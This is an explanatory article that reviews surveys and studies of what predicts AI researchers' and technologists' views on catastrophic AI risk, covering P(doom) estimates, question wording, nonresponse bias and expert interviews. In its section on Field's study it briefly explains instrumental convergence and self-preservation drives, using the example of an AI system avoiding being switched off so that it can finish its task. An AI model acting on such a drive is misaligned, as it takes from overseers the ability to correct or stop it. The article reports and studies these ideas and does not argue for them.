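# What predicts AI researchers' and technologists' attitudes toward catastrophic risk

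## What is being predicted and how it is measured

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Insiders often give their view as a single number, informally called P(doom), which is their probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, calls any such number a wild guess and thinks the outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has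 given 10% to 25%.

All four know the technology well, so ignorance of it cannot explain the spread in their views. Researchers have looked instead at what people have read, who pays them, how readily they take risks, whom they spend time with, and how well they have forecast other things. Whether any of these factors bears on who is right is a separate question. Which factors predict an attitude also depends on what counts as one, and studies of AI risk have used at least four different things.

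### Four kinds of attitude

The most quoted measure is a probability, known as P(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) applies a lesson from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that a good forecast needs an objective definition and a deadline. P(doom) often has neither. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. AI Impacts, a group that has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its organiser concedes in the group's *FAQ* that this wording leaves unclear how much of the probability a respondent gives is for extinction itself.

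Sources can differ even on one person's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50%, far above the range Axios gives, while Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The form of the question also affects the answers. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that such an extreme effect would recur, and points out that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

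Many researchers may have no settled probability and type 5% because the form has a space for a number. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for such numbers hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses are informative, since they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

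O'Donovan and colleagues used something closer to a ranking, asking researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. They classified only 3% of the answers as existential risk and another 4% as alignment and control. A low ranking doesn't rule out a substantial probability. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which they can already see. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of such a ranking in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change and that he had thought much less about AI.

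Policy preferences are a separate kind of attitude. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing does not commit anyone to a pause, let alone to a particular probability of catastrophe, and the signers' published reasons vary. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate, while Laura Weidinger argued that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, society should introduce it with care.

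Conduct is another measure, but it matters a good deal how much a person must give up to act. Signing a letter usually takes much less sacrifice than resigning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, posted in support. Two colleagues can evidently share much of the same alarm while only one of them resigns. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey to find out when researchers would make personal sacrifices to act on a concern. Conduct can also suggest more concern than a person feels. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, though he did not share its founder's level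 of concern.

"Concern" is used below as an umbrella word for several things that studies measure separately: the probability people assign to catastrophe, the worry they rank highest, the policies they support, and actions such as signing an open letter or leaving a job. The same person can seem concerned on some of these measures and not on others. For example, a researcher at a large AI company might put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% but name mass surveillance as her greatest worry. She might oppose a moratorium because she expects less careful rivals to use the time, yet welcome compulsory outside testing. She might have signed an open letter but have no plans to leave her job. A trait that predicts one of these responses need not predict the others. Money, for instance, could plausibly keep her in her job without changing her private estimate of the risk. Two studies that seem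 to contradict each other about the causes of concern may therefore have measured different things.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person thinks a danger is. Risk tolerance is how willing that person is to accept a danger of a given perceived size. Two engineers may agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to proceed. One weighs that risk against the diseases that advanced AI might cure, while the other thinks no company has the right to impose it on people who never consented. More evidence about AI might not resolve their disagreement.

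Psychologists distinguish a person's attitude to risk from their perception of how risky an option is. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) examined whether people who choose differently in different situations have changed their attitude to risk or only their view of how risky the options are. *Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) notes that a person may take risks with money but avoid them in sport because sport seems more dangerous to them, even if their attitude to perceived risk is the same in both.

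Conduct alone is therefore a poor guide to either quantity. *The Economics of p(doom)* observed in 2025 that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned figures of around 10% to 25% and still kept building AI. A high tolerance for risk would explain this, but so would a belief that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so a company that stopped would lose its position and lower the risk very little.

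Some statements include both an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies have said less about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies. Almost all scored below 10% for defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed one as a combination of severity and probability.

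A better method is to ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* did this in 2026 with 111 national security professionals. They are not AI researchers, but their answers show what the method can reveal. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. If the two percentages describe roughly the same people, at least about a fifth of them gave a chance below 5% that still met or exceeded their limit. A survey that recorded only probabilities would have classed them as fairly unconcerned.

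### Whose attitudes

News stories about what "AI experts" believe treat several groups as one. AI researchers publish work on machine learning and related subjects, and the largest surveys draw on them. Safety specialists are a much smaller group working to prevent AI from causing harm, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Engineers build and run the systems, often without publishing, so surveys that find people through their papers miss many of them. Founders and chief executives have the most to gain or lose, in money, career or reputation, from what people believe about AI risk. Other technology workers, from product managers to programmers at firms that merely use AI, appear mainly in polls and open letters.

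The categories overlap (Amodei is a researcher and a founder), and studies define them differently. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors who had published in six leading venues. O'Donovan and colleagues took names from preprints in four subject categories, which brought in social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who apply it; 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These differences in sampling could affect the results. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academics remain somewhat more cautious about speculating on the future, a habit with roots in the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had damaged the field's reputation. Academics' reluctance to discuss extinction may therefore partly reflect a professional norm.

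### What a correlation amounts to

Studies usually report findings about who worries as a correlation (*r*), a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 1, everyone's scores fall on a single rising straight line, while at 0, a straight line through the scores doesn't help predict one measure from the other. In this kind of research, a correlation of 0.2 is weak and 0.5 is strong.

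Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that such a line accounts for, so when *r* = 0.2, the line accounts for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Suppose a personality trait correlates with concern at 0.2. Guessing each researcher's concern from the trait, instead of guessing the overall average every time, would cut the average squared error by 4%. The typical error would shrink by about 2%, which is too little to help in judging an individual.

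The same figure looks more impressive when groups are compared. Suppose 200 researchers are split into a high half and a low half on each measure. If the correlation between the two splits is *r* = 0.2, then 60 of the 100 people high on the trait are also high on concern, compared with 40 of the 100 people low on it. Splitting the scores loses detail, so if 0.2 is instead the correlation between the original scores, and both follow a bell curve, the counts are closer to 56 and 44. If the original scores correlated at 0.5, the counts would be about 67 and 33.

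Small samples give imprecise correlations. With 100 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.38. With 2,500 respondents, the interval narrows to about 0.16 to 0.24.

Two things can also be correlated without either affecting the other. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Age is the confounder, the third factor that produces the correlation. Among children of the same age, the link nearly disappears. If company researchers turned out to worry more than academics, working close to the newest systems might be the cause. But an expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, will arrive soon could both draw people into companies and worry them. A confounder that correlates at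 only 0.45 with each of two otherwise unrelated measures is enough to produce an *r* of 0.2 between them.

An attitude can also affect the factor that seems to predict it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Reading about AI safety may raise concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about it.

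A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University began, the audience's median probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, though the questions also differed in wording and answer format, and AI had advanced for two years between the surveys.

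### People who do not answer

Most people invited to take a survey don't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey.

The possible error from nonresponse has a simple outer limit. Suppose 8% of a population answer a survey and 40% of them say yes. Those yeses make up 0.08 × 0.40 = 3.2% of the population, and the views of the other 92% are unknown. From these figures alone, the true share could be anywhere from 3.2%, if every nonrespondent would have said no, to 95.2%, if every one would have said yes.

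Nobody expects the extremes, and milder assumptions give a more useful range. If people who would say yes are twice as likely to answer as the rest, a 40% result implies a true share of 25%. If they are half as likely, it implies 57%. Survey organisers can make a large imbalance implausible. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they were unlikely to have taken part out of alarm. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence against bias from an excess of worried volunteers, but it doesn't rule out bias from other reasons for not responding.

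Differences in who responds to a survey often distort correlations less than percentages. Suppose half of 2,000 researchers have read the safety literature, and 60% of readers are concerned, compared with 40% of non-readers. If 20% of readers and 10% of non-readers respond, regardless of their opinions, the sample has too many readers and puts overall concern at 53% instead of the true 50%. It still shows concern at 60% among readers and 40% among non-readers. If instead 20% of concerned people and 10% of unconcerned people respond, measured concern rises to 67%, far above the true figure, but readers are still more concerned than non-readers, at 75% compared with 57%.

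A survey can show a false link between reading the safety literature and being concerned when both traits affect who answers. Suppose the two are unrelated, so that half of readers and half of non-readers are concerned. People who have read the literature or are concerned find the survey interesting and answer at a rate of 20%, while everyone else answers at 5%. Among respondents, 50% of readers are concerned, compared with 80% of non-readers, because few unconcerned non-readers answered. An analyst would conclude that reading the safety literature makes people less concerned, and a larger sample collected in the same way would only make this false result look firmer.

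A study can also miss a real link if its sample is too uniform. If nearly all the safety specialists in a study are concerned, as may happen, there is little variation for any trait to predict. A correlation near zero among them is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

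## Surveys of published AI researchers

Since 2016, several large surveys have asked published AI researchers how dangerous they think AI could become. In one, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly permanent. In another, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two surveys asked different questions, so both results could be true of the same people. Some of the surveys also compare researchers by region, sector, gender and seniority, and most of the differences are small.

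### How likely researchers think extinction is

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports 2,778 responses to the second survey between 5 and 24 October 2023, from 15% of the authors contacted. The team offered everyone a $50 reward because a pilot had shown that it raised the response rate.

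All respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They were then asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three direct questions about extinction.

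| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
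| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about control has the highest median, though logically its answer should not exceed the answer to the question above it, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. The same gap between the medians appeared in 2022.

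The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps once more than half of them answer 10% or more. That share rose only from 47% to 51% between these two questions. A difference between two groups' medians can mislead in the same way.

The format of the question seems to matter more than the mention of control. The mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question, even though an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction, especially when respondents have to assume that very powerful AI will exist. Perhaps people who must divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for the worst one, or perhaps some don't count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad.

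The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. On the long-run question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts asked the long-run question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. The median for an extremely good outcome, however, fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all of them authors at two of the six venues.

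The 5% median is less reliable than its steadiness suggests. It stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 even though the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. In 2019, a different team asked authors from the same two conferences about the same outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that the median among its 524 respondents was only 2%.

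AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". The journal article published that October covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so its figures are at least three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

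### What worries researchers most

The 3% figure comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Unlike AI Impacts, they offered no payment. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

The central question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team explained this choice in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that researchers' views are valuable as evidence of current perceptions, not as predictions. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

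No single worry dominated. Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control, the problem of making AI follow human values and stay under human control, had 4.0%, and existential risk ranked sixteenth at 3.4%.

These percentages are low partly because the team divided the answers so finely. Three further categories contain closely related worries: "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One respondent in the safety category warned that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Together the five categories come to at most 12%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one. That is about the size of the largest single category, though most researchers still named something else.

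The 5% and the 3% can both be right, because the first is the median probability researchers gave to extinction and the second is the share who named it as their top worry. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about something else, the median would be 5% and the share would be zero.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why more researchers didn't name extinction. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and it is hard to see disinformation doing more harm than that. Researchers who gave the 5% figure but didn't name extinction probably either didn't mean the number literally or don't worry in proportion to expected harm.

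AI Impacts' own results seem to give some support to both explanations. In 2023 it asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly ranked seventh, also behind manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and bias. These respondents, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% to 10%, ranked their concerns much as the UCL sample did.

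Respondents also seemed to discount the problem because it felt distant. AI Impacts showed some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

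O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but their data support a narrower claim, that few researchers put existential risk first. In their sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, but these answers fit poorly with the conclusion that researchers see AI as ordinary.

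### Seeing high risks and high benefits

Researchers are more positive about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. In an official 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. But a single question about the balance can't distinguish people who see little risk from people who see great risk and even greater benefit.

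Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) tried to separate them. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and used a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the five profiles that emerged:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
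| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected AI to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm. Scientists were about five times as likely as the public to be simply positive, but also about twice as likely to be ambivalent. Knowing more about AI may therefore strengthen people's belief in its power more than it reassures them. The AI Impacts survey fits this reading, since 64% of its respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

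These profiles concern AI's social impacts in general. A scientist could be ambivalent because of deepfakes and unemployment without considering extinction, so the 40.9% figure is weak evidence of attitudes toward catastrophic risk.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and published the results in April 2025. This survey also found that experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

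### How much the wording matters

Two other surveys show how much the result depends on which harm researchers are asked about. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who publish on language processing whether decisions made by AI could plausibly lead this century to a disaster at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The survey included 327 of the 6,323 researchers in its target population, or about 5%.

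Some of those who disagreed were objecting to the comparison. According to IFLScience, respondents wrote that they would have agreed with a less extreme phrasing, and the survey team concluded that 36% understated how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. Respondents may interpret "plausible" differently, so two people who both put the risk at 3% could give opposite answers. The question also refers to decisions made by AI, which seems to exclude a person using AI to build a weapon.

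For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants rated 24 risks and explained their ratings, read one another's anonymous answers and could then revise their own. The panel came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

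The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and organisations carried on as they were. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even if people took practical measures against them.

These numbers are far higher than AI Impacts' 5% and cover a much shorter period. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They also report means, which a few high answers can pull up, and their panel consisted of people with expertise in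 AI risk. They didn't ask about extinction separately, so the study can't show whether such specialists worry about it more than other AI researchers do.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey think its wording pushes respondents towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that not every researcher accepts the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

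O'Donovan and colleagues argue more broadly that AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much of the work on AI safety.

Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that even rough guesses are worth having. She and her co-authors concede in the paper that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that large effects of wording suggest even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. For example, respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for its probability by fixed years implied 34 years.

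Grace's argument is stronger than Dietterich's on the narrower question of whether many researchers take extinction seriously. Dietterich's objection applies to the long-run question, which assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but not to the direct questions, which don't depend on that assumption. More people answered 10% or more to each direct question than to the long-run one. The long-run question also presented "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes equally, and 38% still gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. The survey also included questions about misinformation, bias and inequality.

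The critics are right that the numbers are imprecise. The 5% figure is only a rough measure of opinion, and it does not measure the risk itself.

Question wording is less of a problem for comparisons between groups of researchers. AI Impacts assigned its question versions at random, so men and women, or academics and company staff, should have seen each version in similar proportions. Wording that raised everyone's answer by the same amount would leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

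### Whether development should slow down

Researchers disagree about the right pace of AI development. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 38% chose faster progress, 27% chose the current speed, and 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who chose much slower.

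Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. But frontier development is narrower than AI progress as a whole, and someone could want the leading companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging. The change from 35% to over half could also reflect a different sample, so it isn't good evidence of a trend by itself.

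### Which researchers are more concerned

In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher probabilities on the direct extinction questions. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about such machines, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found a link between concern and familiarity with AI safety. In both cases, it is unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads people to learn more.

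A table in the 2024 preprint gives figures for the long-run question that can't be right. It shows a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Elsewhere the preprint gives both groups a median of 5% on this question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

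Two numbers in the table were probably swapped. Among respondents who had thought more, it shows 41% giving an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance and 71% giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. If those two figures were switched, the shares for an extremely bad outcome would be 41% in this group and 34% among those who had thought less. Weighted by group size, these average 38%, which matches the figure for the whole sample. The printed figures imply a correlation of about 0.36 between thought and concern, while the switched ones imply about 0.07.

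Belief that AGI is coming is also associated with concern about catastrophic risk. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The correlation is only about 0.1 because so few people in either group gave this answer. People who did not think AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

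Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that they were more likely to see more benefits than risks overall. The 5% who worried most about existential risk and those who wanted speed may have been largely different people. Someone who expects very powerful AI has reason to see greater potential benefits and greater potential harms, and which they give more weight may depend on other beliefs, such as whether people can keep control of the AI.

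Region of education had a mixed effect. In 2023, the median extinction probability was 10% among researchers who earned their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who earned it in North America or Europe. Researchers educated in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. But on the long-run question, the medians for an extremely bad outcome were the same, and researchers educated in Asia gave an extremely good outcome a probability of 15%, compared with 10% for those educated in North America. Since a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, the difference in extinction probability is weak evidence that researchers educated in Asia are more concerned.

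Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those in other sectors to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also more often named hype (7% compared with 4%) or jobs (9% compared with 7%) as their greatest worry. They may have had everyday risks in mind when they said the public worries too much, so the two surveys don't conflict.

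The equal medians are evidence against a large effect of employment on what published researchers say about extinction. They are much weaker evidence about staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. "Industry" includes anyone who publishes from any firm, and those staff are probably a small part of it. People in industry were also only 61% as likely as the average to respond. If unconcerned researchers were especially likely to ignore the invitation, the survey would have overstated concern in industry.

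Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, which counts against the idea that concern is mainly found among junior researchers. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average to respond, but if their views are similar to everyone else's, their lower response rate would barely change the overall result.

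The differences between men and women depend on what the survey asked. In Pew's survey, male experts were more positive than female experts about AI's effects. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry, and women were more in favor of regulators considering how AI affects different groups. But women in AI Impacts' sample generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. None of these results shows that women in AI research give extinction a higher probability than men, and the AI Impacts result suggests they may give it a lower one. Women were only about a tenth of those AI Impacts contacted, and they responded less often than men, so its estimate for them is fairly imprecise.

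Politics and media habits may also predict researchers' attitudes. Bao, Calice and Brossard tested whether political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption were linked to their five profiles. Their study is better suited to explaining general attitudes to AI than fear of extinction, because two scientists with the same ideology and profile could still differ widely on how likely extinction is.

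| Predictor | Direction | Size | Which surveys agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thought about smarter-than-human AI | Higher probability of extinction | Median 9% compared with 5%; correlation perhaps 0.07 on the long-run question | AI Impacts; Field found a similar pattern for familiarity with AI safety |
| Belief that AGI is inevitable | More likely to name existential risk or alignment as top worry, but also to want faster development | 5% compared with 1%; correlation about 0.1 | UCL only |
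| First degree in Asia | Higher probability of extinction, but no difference for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 10% compared with 5% | AI Impacts only |
| Working in industry | No difference in probability of extinction; more likely to say the public worries too much | Median 5% in both sectors | AI Impacts on probability; UCL on public worry |
| Seniority | Little effect | Close to zero | AI Impacts only |
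| Being a woman | Less positive about AI and more worried about bias, but expects less extreme outcomes | Bias: 8% compared with 4% | Pew and UCL on general attitudes; AI Impacts on extreme outcomes |

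## Interviews and reading experiments with AI experts

Large surveys show which researchers are concerned about catastrophic risk, but reveal little about what those researchers know of the arguments for it. In smaller studies, researchers have rated their own knowledge, read texts about the risk or discussed it for up to an hour. One of these studies, by Severin Field, is a main source for the claim that sceptical experts are mostly unfamiliar with the case for concern, but its data support only a weaker conclusion.

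### What experts know and what they believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. All the participants had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading conference, but most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

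Participants rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms on a five-step scale, from "never heard of it" (0) to "know it well" (4). One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. A system built to run a warehouse, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail at the job. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for controlling and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them.

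Many participants didn't know some AI safety terms: 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the AI alignment problem. The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many were also unfamiliar with some machine-learning terms. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

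Participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The paper does not define catastrophic risk.

| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
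| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
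| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Views on when AGI should be built fit the same pattern. Agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

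These clusters group answers rather than people. Field linked two answers if they correlated at 0.25 or more, a threshold low enough for many people to hold mixed views. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Safety researchers differed sharply from academics and industry staff on whether the risks are overstated. The gap between the latter two groups was much smaller, at 0.3 points, and could easily be due to chance, because only about 14 people from industry answered. All three groups gave similar answers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge.

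### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

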